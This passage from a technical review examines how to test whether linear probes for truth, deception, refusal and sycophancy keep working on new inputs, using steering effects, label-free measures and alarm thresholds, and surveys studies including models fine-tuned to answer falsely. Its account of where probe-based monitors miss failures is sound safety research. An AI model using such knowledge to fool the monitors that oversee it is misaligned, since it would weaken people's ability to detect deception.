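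A steering strength that passes one coherence check can still impair the model on other tasks. Raj selected strengths that reduced accuracy by at most 3 percentage points on three benchmarks, but the same strengths reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics by about 10 points on average. The coherence check should therefore resemble the task on which the tester measures the effect.

### Fixing the settings before testing new inputs

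The tester should choose the direction, sign, strength, layers and tokens on familiar inputs and keep them fixed on the new inputs. If the tester retunes the strength on the new inputs, a stronger intervention may restore the effect and hide the weakening that the check is meant to detect. One of the several strengths tried may also seem to work by chance.

Keeping the settings fixed barely weakens the effect when the new inputs are of the same type. Raj chose each layer and strength on one set of questions and tested them unchanged on similar new questions, where the average effect was 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the first set. A clear drop on new inputs would therefore be hard to blame on settings that happened to suit the original questions.

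A fixed push can still have less effect on new inputs. In Llama-style models, each layer rescales the activation to a standard length before using it, so the push has less effect if the new inputs produce longer activations. Raj divides the push's length by the average length of the activations, and a tester can compute this ratio on both sets of inputs without labels. If the ratio is lower on the new inputs, the effect may weaken even if the probe still works.

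Removing and reflecting have another problem because both depend on the mean, μ. If the average component shifts by δ on the new inputs, reflecting about the old mean moves every activation by an extra 2δ. The tester can recompute the mean without labels, but the mean also shifts when the share of true statements changes. Adding doesn't use the mean, so it is the easiest operation to compare across the two sets. I would run it first and use removal as a second test.

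### The "necessity check" experiment

The 2026 post *A necessity check for linear safety probes* argues that testers usually stop after showing that a direction detects a behaviour and can steer it, and that they should also remove it. The experiment covered four model families and two behaviours, refusal and sycophancy, with difference-in-means and logistic-regression directions. According to the post, every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on held-out data, and stronger pushes along every direction had steadily larger effects. But removing the direction did not always reduce the behaviour:

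| Model, behaviour and layer | Difference in means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal, 12 | Reduced | Reduced |
| Gemma-2, refusal, 18 | Rose by 3 percentage points | Reduced |
| Llama-3, sycophancy, 12 | Reduced | No effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal, 14 | Not reduced (AUROC 0.49) | Not reduced at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The AUROC of 0.49 in the last row contradicts the stated minimum of 0.91, and the post doesn't explain the discrepancy. The low figure might come from a different checkpoint (a saved version of the model). If it describes the tested direction, that direction did no better than chance, so its failure isn't an example of a good detector that the model doesn't need.

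The proposed explanation is that some difference-in-means directions consist mostly of a confound, such as formality or sentence length. Removing such a direction would delete the confound and leave the part that drives behaviour. The evidence is the whitening comparison described earlier, in which the cosine between the plain and whitened directions was 0.12 for Mistral and 0.54 for Gemma, but at least 0.92 for refusal in Llama-3 and 1.00 for sycophancy. In Gemma, removing the whitened direction cut refusals by 17 percentage points, whereas removing the plain one raised them by 3.

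The post turns this into a protocol for each checkpoint:

1. Compute the plain and whitened directions from labelled examples, and take their cosine.
2. Use the plain direction if the cosine is at least 0.80, and the whitened one otherwise.
3. Remove that direction at every token, and compute a 95% confidence interval for the change in how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Accept the direction if the whole interval lies on the expected side of zero, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

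Over 22 cases, the protocol found 17 usable directions and raised 5 alarms, all correct by the post's count. This is less impressive than it sounds, partly because the author chose the threshold of 0.80 after seeing that no cosine fell between 0.55 and 0.92. The threshold was therefore set and tested on the same data. The author acknowledges this and is least confident that the threshold will carry over to other behaviours. The last step also removes a direction to decide whether it is usable, which is apparently how the post defines a usable direction, so only the choice between plain and whitened directions could have gone wrong.

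An alarm is not enough to support the post's conclusion that no linear direction at that layer controls the behaviour, because the protocol tries only one direction per case and a wide interval may just mean too few examples. The experiment also didn't test whether a lost effect predicts a drop in the probe's accuracy on new kinds of input. For predicting such a drop, the protocol is most useful as a preliminary step to confirm that removing the direction has an effect on familiar inputs.

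## Measuring the effect and deciding when it is a warning

To decide whether two sets of steered outputs warrant a warning, the tester needs a measure of the effect's size and a rule for how large a drop should trigger the warning. The normalised indirect effect (NIE) and relative steerability, a ratio for testing steering under distribution shift, both need labels for the new inputs, which is also the main problem with using accuracy as a measure. A simpler measure needs no labels but is easier to misread.

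### The normalised indirect effect

Marks and Tegmark end each prompt with "This statement is:" and record the model's probability of answering "TRUE" minus its probability of answering "FALSE". PD⁺ is the average of this difference over true statements, and PD⁻ is the average over false ones. An asterisk marks the average when the model runs with the push. There is one formula for each direction:

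NIE (false to true) = (PD⁻* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

NIE (true to false) = (PD⁺* − PD⁺) / (PD⁻ − PD⁺)

The NIE is the change that steering causes divided by the natural gap between the classes. Suppose false statements average −0.6 and true ones +0.6, and steering raises the false average to +0.36. The change is 0.96 and the gap is 1.2, so the NIE is 0.80.

The numerator and denominator of the NIE both require labels, because the tester has to know which new statements are true before averaging over them. Those labels are also enough to measure the probe's accuracy, so the NIE can't be available sooner than accuracy.

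A smaller denominator can also hide a weaker effect. Suppose the model is less sure about the new statements, so the false ones average −0.2 and the true ones +0.2. If the push raises the false ones to +0.2, the NIE is 1.0, even though the change in output has fallen from 0.96 to 0.40. Reporting the numerator and denominator separately avoids this problem.

Wrong labels inflate the NIE in a similar way. If a fifth of the labels in each class are wrong, the measured gap shrinks to 60% of its true size. If the push also moves both classes equally, the NIE is two-thirds too high. This is a risk for deception, because many of Kumar's supposedly deceptive responses contained the correct answer.

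Using the probe's own scores as labels doesn't help much. If the probe has reversed, as the early-layer city probe did on negated sentences, the tester's "true" group consists of false statements. The denominator turns negative, and so does the NIE if the push still raises the probability of "TRUE". A negative NIE does reveal a problem, but only because the probe disagrees with the model's own answers, which the tester could see without steering. For deception, comparing the probe with the model's answers is of little use, because a deception probe is meant to work when nobody can trust those answers.

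### Steerability and relative steerability

The NIE uses only one push strength. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, use seven, from −1.5 to +1.5 times a difference-in-means vector. Each of their test questions has two possible answers, one of which shows the behaviour of interest. At each strength, they take the model's logit (its raw score for a possible next token) for that answer and subtract its logit for the other. They average these differences over the dataset, fit a line to the seven averages, and call its slope the steerability, s.

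Measuring steerability requires labels when the answer that shows the behaviour changes from question to question. In Tan and colleagues' data, that answer may be "A" for one question and "B" for the next, so the tester needs an answer key. No key is necessary if every question asks whether a statement is true, because the positive answer is always "TRUE".

To test a direction on shifted inputs, Tan and colleagues define relative steerability. If v_A is the direction fitted on familiar data and v_B is one fitted on the new data D_B, then

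relative steerability = s(v_A, D_B) / s(v_B, D_B)

A value of 1 means the old direction steers the new inputs as well as one fitted to them. This comparison helps explain why an effect is weaker on new inputs. Suppose the old direction's slope is 2.0 on familiar inputs and 1.0 on new ones. If the newly fitted direction also has a slope of 1.0, the new inputs may just be harder to steer. If its slope is 2.0, the model still responds to the concept but along a different direction, which is a stronger warning about the old probe.

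Fitting v_B takes labelled examples of the new inputs, probably hundreds. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 random examples varied widely from sample to sample, while those computed from 200 to 500 were nearly identical (cosines above 0.99). A tester with that many labels could measure the probe's accuracy directly and perhaps train a new probe. With fewer, v_B will probably steer poorly, which makes the old direction look better than it is. The ratio is also unstable when its denominator is small, so Tan and colleagues drop cases with a baseline slope below 0.25, where the ratio is probably just noise.

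### A measure without labels

The label-free version keeps the idea of a slope but fixes the positive answer in advance. For each input, let L(α) be the log-odds of that answer under a push of strength α, for example log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE). This equals the difference between the two logits. Push each input both ways and compute

e = [L(+α) − L(−α)] / 2α

The mean of e over all inputs is the average change in log-odds per unit of push. If one unit is the class gap from the training data, this average has the same units on familiar and new inputs.

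Pushing both ways cancels any change that is the same in both directions. The logistic-regression direction for deception described earlier raised the NIE at both +2 and −2, and applying the same formula to the NIE gives a slope of −0.06.

Log-odds are better than probabilities here because a probability has less room to change when it is near 0 or 1. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but raises 0.95 only to 0.99. If the model is more confident about the new inputs, an effect measured in probabilities will shrink even though the push changes the log-odds by as much as before. The NIE has this weakness because it uses probabilities.

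Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) offer some theoretical support for the measure in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They argue that if a model represents a concept linearly, a push of strength m adds the same amount, a·m, to the log-odds on every input, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve as the push grows. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say statements typical of a persona, such as a psychopathic one. A formula based on the linear assumption predicted the model's average behaviour on held-out steering strengths with a correlation of 0.98. But the S-shape held only for moderate pushes, and for two of the five personas the usable range was half as wide as for the others. The tester should therefore check that several strengths give about the same log-odds slope, on the new inputs as well as the familiar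 ones.

Very strong pushes make the measure useless. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that if every token gets the push, the output comes to depend only on the direction and not on the prompt as the push grows. L(+α) and L(−α) then approach two constants that are the same for any input. In that limit, the measured effect is identical on familiar and new inputs, so the check can't give a warning. The paper suggests first finding the strength at which the output starts to degenerate, then looking for a suitable strength below it.

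### What the label-free measure loses

The tester needs the natural gap as a reference to interpret a change in the slope. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 might mean that the direction no longer represents the concept, or that the model gives less extreme answers to everything in the new set.

The average effect also depends on the mix of classes. Suppose the effect is 1.0 on false statements and 0.6 on true ones. With equal numbers of each, the mean is 0.80, but if 80% of the new statements are true, it falls to 0.68, even though the effect within each class is unchanged. Unlabelled inputs alone aren't enough to tell whether the effect has weakened or the mix has changed. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the error rate implied by the unlabelled inputs depends on whether we assume that only the mix of classes has changed or that the link between inputs and labels has stayed fixed.

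An average can also hide opposite effects on different inputs. Braun and colleagues found that across 36 datasets, steering moved about a third of answers the wrong way (3% to 50%, depending on the dataset), even though the average effect was positive. If the positive answer is fixed, the tester can measure the share of inputs with negative e without needing labels. A rise in that share is worth reporting even if the mean stays the same.

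The most serious loss is that the measure can't detect a change in the labels alone. A statement about who holds an office can become false overnight without any change in the text or in the model's computation. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of label-free monitors for a model that makes predictions from tables, simulated this kind of change by altering the labels and leaving the inputs untouched. On nine of ten datasets, the monitor's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value, while the model's accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. The monitor also made the opposite error, detecting changes in the mix of classes wherever they noticeably changed the inputs, even though they hardly affected accuracy. Steering would also miss a change in the labels alone, since it too uses only the inputs.

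### Asking the model or watching what it does

The measures so far use the model's answer to a question about a text. The tester can instead let the model write a reply under steering and measure how much its behaviour changes. The two methods can give different results. In Bajwa and Poesio's model, the push that made replies highly sycophantic but incoherent also made the model less likely to describe a given transcript as sycophantic (an NIE of −0.53). The incoherence may partly explain this. For deception and high-stakes situations, steering on new inputs mostly changed the answers and hardly changed the replies.

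Bajwa and Poesio suggest measuring the model's answer if the probe will be used as a monitor, and its behaviour if the goal is to control the model. That seems sensible for a probe that reads texts, such as a truth probe. A probe meant to catch the model's own deception is a harder case, because the model may use one mechanism to recognise deception in someone else's transcript and another to produce its own. Ideally, a tester would then measure both the model's answer and its behaviour.

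Testing with one-word answers takes less compute and gives less noisy results, because the tester can read the probabilities directly instead of sampling text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that when questions range evenly from easy to hard, reading probabilities cuts the variance of the average score by two-thirds compared with grading one sampled answer per question. Sampling can also miss an effect completely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that steering may make the relevant words several times more probable while leaving them too rare to appear in the text.

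The question in the prompt may change what the test measures. Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on bare statements, then steered the model inside a prompt with two worked examples and a question. That prompt directs the model to assess whether the statement is true, which it might not do otherwise. The tester should use exactly the same question for both sets of inputs.

Measuring generated behaviour also requires a judge that can recognise it. If a judge could identify deception reliably, the tester could use it to label the model's outputs on the new inputs and measure the probe's accuracy directly. A weaker judge can still help measure an average change. Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a judge's biases cancel when it rates the same model before and after a change, as long as those biases stay the same. Under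 distribution shift, the biases may differ between familiar and new inputs, and then they would not cancel.

When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning might also hide the effect of steering. Kaplan fine-tuned such a model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. As the harmful share grew, readings of the model's internal state moved steadily, but its answers hardly changed until the share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily too. Kaplan changed the model's weights rather than its activations, so the result may not carry over to steering. If it does, and the new inputs prompt more reasoning than the familiar ones, the effect on behaviour could shrink for that reason alone.

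### What "earlier" and "more reliable" mean

To test whether a drop in the causal effect gives an earlier warning than a drop in accuracy, an experimenter can apply a graded series of shifts, such as the same questions in increasingly unusual styles, and measure the mean effect and the AUROC at each step. The effect gives the earlier warning if it falls below its threshold at a milder shift than the one at which the AUROC falls below its own threshold.

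The experimenter has to set both thresholds before running the series and on equal terms. Otherwise, one measure could look better only because its threshold is more sensitive. A fair method is to compare random batches of familiar inputs, where nothing has changed, and choose thresholds that both measures cross equally often by chance, say in 5% of comparisons. Kaplan calls this a null test. Over ten independent steps, a 5% chance at each step gives about a 40% chance of at least one false crossing. Requiring two crossings in a row would reduce this chance but delay the warning.

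To measure reliability, the experimenter also needs a definition of failure, such as an AUROC below 0.85 on a large labelled sample. The false-alarm rate is how often a shift triggers an alarm when the probe still works, and the missed-failure rate is how often a shift triggers no alarm when the probe has failed. The causal effect is more reliable than accuracy on a small labelled sample if one of its error rates is lower and the other is no higher. If it has fewer false alarms but more missed failures, the choice depends on which error does more harm.

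These rates are calculated over shifts rather than individual inputs, so estimating them takes many different shifts. Ten probe failures with no misses would still be consistent with a true missed-failure rate of up to 26%. Rates measured on known shifts also may not hold for a new one. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sets alarm thresholds for robots by controlling false alarms and early detection together. Its guarantees depend on new episodes being like those used for calibration, so they weaken as the shift grows and a warning matters most.

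### The four outcomes

When labels are available, each shift leads to one of four outcomes:

| Accuracy | Effect | Meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | The probe still works here | Keep using it, and repeat the check when the inputs change again |
| Holds | Falls | False alarm | Keep the probe, look for another cause of the weaker effect, and don't rely on the effect for these inputs |
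| Falls | Holds | Missed failure | Look for reversed or shifted scores, then recalibrate or retrain the probe |
| Falls | Falls | Correct warning | Stop relying on the scores and retrain with labels from the new inputs |

Without labels, the tester sees only whether the effect has fallen. If it has, the next step is to label a random sample of the new inputs and measure the probe's AUROC on them. The sample should not be limited to inputs with extreme scores, which the probe may rank more easily than the rest. If the effect has held, this is mildly reassuring at best, because the probe may still have failed.

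The table applies only when intervening along the probe's direction had an effect on familiar inputs. Some probes are useful detectors even though intervening along their directions has no such effect. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along the directions of probes for hallucination (a model making things up) corrected 0% of errors in models of several architectures and sizes.

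Whether a probe's accuracy holds on new inputs can depend on how the tester measures it. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a monitor with a fixed cut-off will flag far more inputs. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites a similar case, in which further training of a model mostly shifted its probes' scores and left the rankings intact. A steering test could easily miss such a shift, because steering can have the same effect whatever the starting scores. A histogram of the scores would show the shift without labels, but the average score also rises when positive examples become more common.

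### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are made up. A tester measures the label-free effect on 200 familiar inputs and 200 new ones. The mean effect is 0.80 on the familiar inputs and 0.60 on the new ones, with a standard deviation of 0.40 in both sets. The tester also has 100 labelled examples per class from each set. On these, the AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.93.

The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of inputs, here 0.40/√200 = 0.028. For the difference between two independent means, Miller gives the formula

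SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(0.028² + 0.028²) = 0.04

The drop of 0.20 is therefore five standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.28, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The standard error of an AUROC depends on its value and on the number of examples in each class. The usual approximation, the Hanley–McNeil formula, gives about 0.016 at an AUROC of 0.95 and 0.019 at 0.93. The difference then has a standard error of 0.025, so the drop of 0.02 is only 0.8 standard errors and could easily be chance. For a drop of 0.02 to equal two standard errors, each set would need about 600 labelled examples per class. Small test sets are common. For example, one of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes had an AUROC of 0.818 on a set of 54 examples, with a 95% interval of 0.70 to 0.93.

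The table adds a second case, in which the probe gets much worse but the effect barely changes:

| | Effect falls first | Accuracy falls first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effect | 0.80 to 0.60 | 0.80 to 0.76 |
| Standard error of the drop | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Drop in standard errors | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| AUROC | 0.95 to 0.93 | 0.95 to 0.80 |
| Standard error of the drop | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| Drop in standard errors | 0.8 | 4.3 |

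A drop of more than 0.066 in the effect or 0.037 in the AUROC triggers an alarm, with each threshold set to give a 5% false-alarm rate. Only the effect drops enough to trigger an alarm in the first case, and only the AUROC does in the second. Even with only 30 labelled examples per class, the second case's drop in AUROC would be 2.3 standard errors.

In the second case, the tester should also not conclude that the effect is unchanged. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 0.04 to a drop of 0.12, so the effect could plausibly have shrunk by up to 15%. Kaplan recommends always reporting such a bound when a test detects no change.

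### Why a clear drop is not proof of failure

The figure of five standard errors assumes that the inputs are independent. If the 200 inputs are paraphrases of a few statements, or sentences about the same few cities, they carry less information than 200 independent ones. When Miller corrected for related questions, the standard error on one reading test tripled. If the error in the example also tripled, the drop would be only about 1.6 standard errors.

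If each new input is a rewritten version of a familiar one, such as its negation, the tester can also reduce the standard error by subtracting the two effects within each pair. With a correlation of 0.5 between the paired effects, the standard error in the example would fall from 0.04 to 0.028, and the same drop would be seven standard errors.

Even a perfectly measured drop shows only that the average effect changed, and several possible causes have nothing to do with the probe. If activations on the new inputs are a third longer, a push of fixed size is a quarter smaller relative to them. If the effect shrinks in proportion, this alone would lower it from 0.80 to 0.60. A different mix of classes could also cause part of the drop. Or the model may now rely on other evidence to answer, while the concept is still just as readable along the probe's direction.

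Whether a drop is statistically significant also depends on how many inputs the tester uses. With 20,000 inputs in each set, a drop from 0.80 to 0.79 would be 2.5 standard errors, although it would hardly matter. An alarm rule therefore needs a minimum drop size as well as a significance test.

The best way to choose how large a drop counts as a warning is to measure the effect on shifts where the probe's performance is known. Kaplan calibrated the behavioural test with "known doses", fine-tuning models on data with a controlled share of harmful advice and recording how much the measurements changed. The equivalent for the causal check is to build several labelled shifts of increasing severity and record the effect and the AUROC at each step. If a drop of 0.20 in the effect usually came with an AUROC below 0.85, the tester would have good reason to suspend the monitor while labelling a sample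 of new inputs. If the AUROC usually stayed near 0.93, the monitor could keep running during the labelling.

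## Truth directions tested on new inputs

A tester needs four numbers to tell which of the four outcomes a shift produces: the probe's accuracy and the causal effect, each on familiar inputs and on new ones. The main experiments on truth directions give at most three of these, usually omitting the effect on familiar inputs. They show how strong the effect can be on new inputs and how weakly it is related to accuracy. They can't show whether the effect falls earlier than accuracy, because none of them tests the same direction on a series of increasingly severe shifts.

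### City directions and Spanish words

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark tested whether a truth direction found on one subject works on another. They took directions from statements about cities or the sizes of numbers and used them to steer LLaMA-2 while it judged statements like "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". The table gives the normalised indirect effects (NIEs) on the Spanish statements for some of these directions. In each cell, the first figure is for pushing false statements towards truth, and the second is for pushing true ones towards falsehood.

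| Training statements | Direction | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| "Larger than" | Difference in means | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.68, 0.27 |

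In the 13B model, the two city directions had very different effects, although their probes were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements.

Marks and Tegmark report the effect of the difference-in-means direction on new inputs but give no NIE on city statements, where it could have been 0.8 or 1.2. Their results therefore cannot show whether the effect declined, though the natural reading is that accuracy and effect both held.

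The logistic-regression result is harder to interpret. If that direction steered the model well on city statements, the NIE of 0.13 was a false alarm, because the probe still worked on Spanish words. If the direction had little effect on city statements either, the check did not apply, because there was no effect to lose. The second explanation is more likely, since classifying directions usually steer weakly. Repeating the intervention on held-out city statements would have shown which explanation was right.

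The place where a model stores its result can also change with the subject. When Marks and Tegmark copied activations from one prompt to another, LLaMA-2-70B seemed to summarise statements about cities at their closing punctuation, but it did not do this for statements about Spanish words. Steering at those tokens might therefore have less effect on the Spanish statements, even if a probe could still read truth there. This could partly explain why the city direction closed only 58% of the gap from false to true in the larger model, but it can't be the whole reason, because the same direction closed 89% of the gap from true to false.

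### More accurate but less effective

Some of the training statements compared numbers, as in "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four". Adding "smaller than" statements made the probes more accurate on statements about Spanish words, and every kind of probe trained on the mixture classified over 95% of those statements correctly in both the 13B and 70B models. But in the 13B model, training on the mixture lowered the difference-in-means probe's NIE from 0.71 to 0.26 for false statements and from 0.79 to 0.53 for true ones. In the 70B model, the probe's NIE hardly changed.

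Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and don't explain it, but their plots suggest a possible reason. In the 13B model, true and false "larger than" statements separate in nearly the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements. The difference in means could be t + s for "larger than" and t − s for "smaller than", where t tracks truth in both and s reverses. An even mixture would then cancel s and leave only t. If the model responds roughly linearly, s supplied between a third and nearly two-thirds of the original effect, even though s can't be truth, since its relation to truth reverses when "larger" becomes "smaller". In the 70B model, the two kinds of statement separate along a common direction, so little would cancel, which fits the unchanged NIE.

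A stronger steering effect doesn't necessarily mean a better probe. On Spanish words, the "larger than" direction steered the 13B model much more strongly than the mixed direction but classified less accurately. This comparison isn't an example of any of the four outcomes because it involves two directions on the same inputs.

Broader training sometimes strengthens steering. Adding negated sentences to the city statements raised the false-to-true NIE from 0.77 to 0.85 in the 13B model and from 0.58 to 0.81 in the 70B model.

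### A direction for likely text

Marks and Tegmark also built a direction based on how likely text was, not whether it was true. They took passages generated by a language model and ended each with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. They then used the difference in means between the two groups as a "truth" direction on the Spanish statements.

Pushing false statements along this direction worked surprisingly well, closing 70% of the gap in the 13B model and 68% in the 70B model, where the city direction had closed only 58%. This direction was less effective at making true statements look false, with NIEs of 0.54 and 0.27.

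A possible explanation is that truth and likelihood almost coincide on these statements. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a Spanish statement correlates with its truth at 0.95, so probes trained on likely text classified the Spanish statements accurately. But when the statements contain "not", the correlation is −0.89. For example, "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" is true, but "giraffe" is an unlikely ending. On datasets where likelihood and truth conflict like this, these probes did worse than chance.

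Suppose a tester had mistaken the likelihood direction for a truth direction and validated it on plain Spanish statements. Both accuracy and the steering effect would have looked good. On negated statements, accuracy would have collapsed. If making a negated statement seem more likely still made the model answer "TRUE", the steering effect would have held and the check would have missed the failure. If the model handled likelihood differently in negated statements, the effect might have fallen or reversed, correctly warning the tester. Marks and Tegmark did not steer on negated statements, so their experiment shows the danger but not whether steering would have revealed it.

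The uneven NIEs are a possible clue that something is wrong with the likelihood direction. In the 70B model, it closed 27% of the gap from true to false, while every direction trained on true and false statements closed at least 89%. A tester with some labelled examples could notice the unevenness by comparing the effects on true and false statements, but not by only pushing false statements towards truth.

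### Models trained to answer falsely

The other early test, also from 2023, shifted to inputs where the model's answer can differ from the truth. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve tasks, which gave 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, the mistake was to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high.

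On Alice's prompts, the model's answer is also the correct one, so a probe trained there could have learned to predict either correctness or the model's answer. On Bob's prompts, where the model was about to give a wrong answer, probes in the middle layers mostly still matched the correct answer. Probes in later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong answer instead.

Mallen and colleagues wanted to know whether directions with more causal influence would transfer better, as some theories of causality predict. In the reflection experiment described earlier, they used 300 examples per run and measured how well the model's answers still agreed with Bob's labels. Difference-in-means directions had a much larger effect than logistic-regression ones.

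The difference in means had a much stronger causal effect than logistic regression, but its transfer was about the same or slightly worse. On the move from Alice's prompts to Bob's, the difference in means recovered 76% of the AUROC gap between untruthful and truthful contexts, and logistic regression recovered 81%. When the questions also became harder, the figures were 69% and 68%. This comparison is between methods, so a change in one direction's effect could still be informative.

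The effect was also relatively small in the middle layers, where difference-in-means probes transferred best. The researchers suggest that the model may handle altered activations poorly because errors accumulate over the remaining layers. If so, the small effect would not mean that the model makes little use of the direction in those layers.

The task itself gives another reason to expect a weak effect. Suppose the model works out Bob's answer from the rule for his mistakes, without using the correct answer. Changing a direction that represents the correct answer would then leave Bob's answer unchanged, and the check would wrongly flag a working probe. The check would also pass a probe that reads the answer the model is about to give, because changing that direction would still have a strong effect, even though the probe would be wrong about the truth.

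Mallen and colleagues measured the effect of reflecting along the probe's direction on Bob's prompts but not on Alice's, so we can't tell whether the effect fell. The middle-layer result looks like a false alarm because the probe mostly still works and the effect is weak, but the effect may have been just as weak on Alice's prompts.

### A general direction that steers slightly the wrong way

Bob's prompts are artificial. Ying and colleagues tested truth directions on ordinary factual questions to see whether a direction that detects falsehood across many domains also influences the model's answers.

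They separated general from domain-specific directions in two stages:

1. Train a probe on all domains together, remove its direction from the activations, and train another probe on what remains. Repeating this gives a series of general directions at right angles to each other.
2. With the general directions removed, train probes on one domain at a time. These can use only the information that the general directions left behind.

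In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the strongest general direction's accuracy ranged across domains from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on a test about insider trading. Most domain-specific directions were accurate on their own domain and near chance on the others.

For the steering test, Ying and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,024 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and calculated

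d = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

They then added one direction at a time at layer 15, with a strength of −2, and measured the change in d. A positive change means the model favours the correct answer more strongly. The average change over 14 domain-specific directions was +0.05, while the single general direction gave −0.07. The sycophancy-specific direction lowered d more than the general one did.

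A steering strength of −2 presumably pushes the model towards honesty, because Ying and colleagues call lying responses positive and honest ones negative when describing one of their datasets. They don't state the convention for the steering test outright. If it were reversed, the general direction would have the expected effect and most of the specific ones would have the opposite effect. Steering with +2 as well would have helped, because a direction that represents truth should have opposite effects at the two strengths.

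The effects are also very small. A change of +0.05 raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%, and −0.07 lowers them by about 7%. If the correct answer started with 90% of the probability shared between the two, steering would change that to 90.4% or 89.4%. The average changes were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, on the tenth of questions where the model already favoured the correct answer most strongly. They were close to zero where it initially favoured the wrong answer, so steering along the specific directions did not correct the model's mistakes.

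The changes in each answer's probability are more informative than the averages. The effective domain-specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less probable and left the correct one nearly unchanged. The general direction made both answers more probable, the wrong one more so. This looks more like a broad change to the model's output that happens to favour wrong answers slightly than a push towards falsehood. Ying and colleagues describe no comparison with random directions, which would show how large a change of this kind an arbitrary push produces.

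The experiment shifts from classifying statements and lies to answering questions, but the shift is larger for some directions than for others. Many of the specific directions came from datasets of factual statements, which are fairly close to SimpleQA, whereas the general direction also had to cover sycophantic lies.

These numbers are not enough to establish any of the four outcomes, because Ying and colleagues report neither the probes' accuracy on SimpleQA answers nor the effect of steering on the training domains. The general probe may well classify SimpleQA answers correctly, since its training data includes factual statements. Even so, its weak steering effect would be a false alarm only if steering along the same direction had worked on inputs from the training domains.

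### Steering one sentence and reading the next

The tests so far measure a direction's effect on the model's answers. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, instead measured how steering the model on one sentence changes the probe's output on a later one.

The prompts begin with a school science question, followed by one or more premises and a hypothesis, which is a proposed answer. In one example, the question is why fog reduces visibility, and the premise "Fog is made of water droplets" supports the hypothesis that water droplets scatter light. Other prompts contain a wrong answer that the premises contradict.

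Schouten and colleagues shifted LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the end of each premise towards falsehood in layers 8 to 14, by the distance between the average activations for true and false statements. They then used the same direction to estimate the probability that the hypothesis was true. This probability fell for hypotheses the premise supported and rose for those it contradicted, as expected if the model now treats the premise as false. The largest change was about ten percentage points. Directions found by logistic regression had a smaller effect than those found by difference in means, as in the earlier experiments.

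The opposite signs are a good control, because the scores for both kinds of hypothesis would have moved the same way if the effect of steering had simply carried over from one sentence to the next. The result therefore suggests that the model uses something along the direction when it relates the two sentences. It doesn't show that the model's answers would change, since the experiment measured only the probe's score.

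Such a test could be useful for monitoring. It needs pairs of sentences whose logical relation is known, but no truth labels, and a tester could write the pairs in the style of the new inputs. However, the probe being tested is also used to measure the result. If it is inaccurate on hypotheses in the new inputs, a small measured effect could mean either that the premise no longer influences the hypothesis or that the probe no longer detects that influence.

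The paper changes the type of input between training and testing, but not in its steering experiment. Some probes were trained on hypotheses alone and then tested on hypotheses that followed a premise. In LLaMA-2-7B, a logistic-regression probe of this kind gave supported hypotheses an average probability of 0.78 and contradicted ones 0.24, so it carried over fairly well. But it also responded to premises that should have made no difference. On average, a premise of random letters moved the probe's output about as far from its no-premise value as the real premise did. Including premises in training roughly halved this problem.

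Here the probe would appear to work if judged by its average over well-formed prompts, but nonsense in the context can mislead it. Schouten and colleagues did not compare the effect of steering on these two kinds of prompt, so their study does not show any of the four outcomes. The probe's reading mostly held, but whether the steering effect changed is unknown.

### Splitting a truth direction into features

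Two studies from September 2026 examine why a probe's direction may or may not influence the model, but neither tests the direction on a new kind of input.

Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma-2-9B to judge factual statements deceptively, and tested a truth direction at layer 20 that separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They split this direction with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set, here 16,384. For each feature, they calculated how closely it aligned with the truth direction and how sensitive the model's answer was to that feature.

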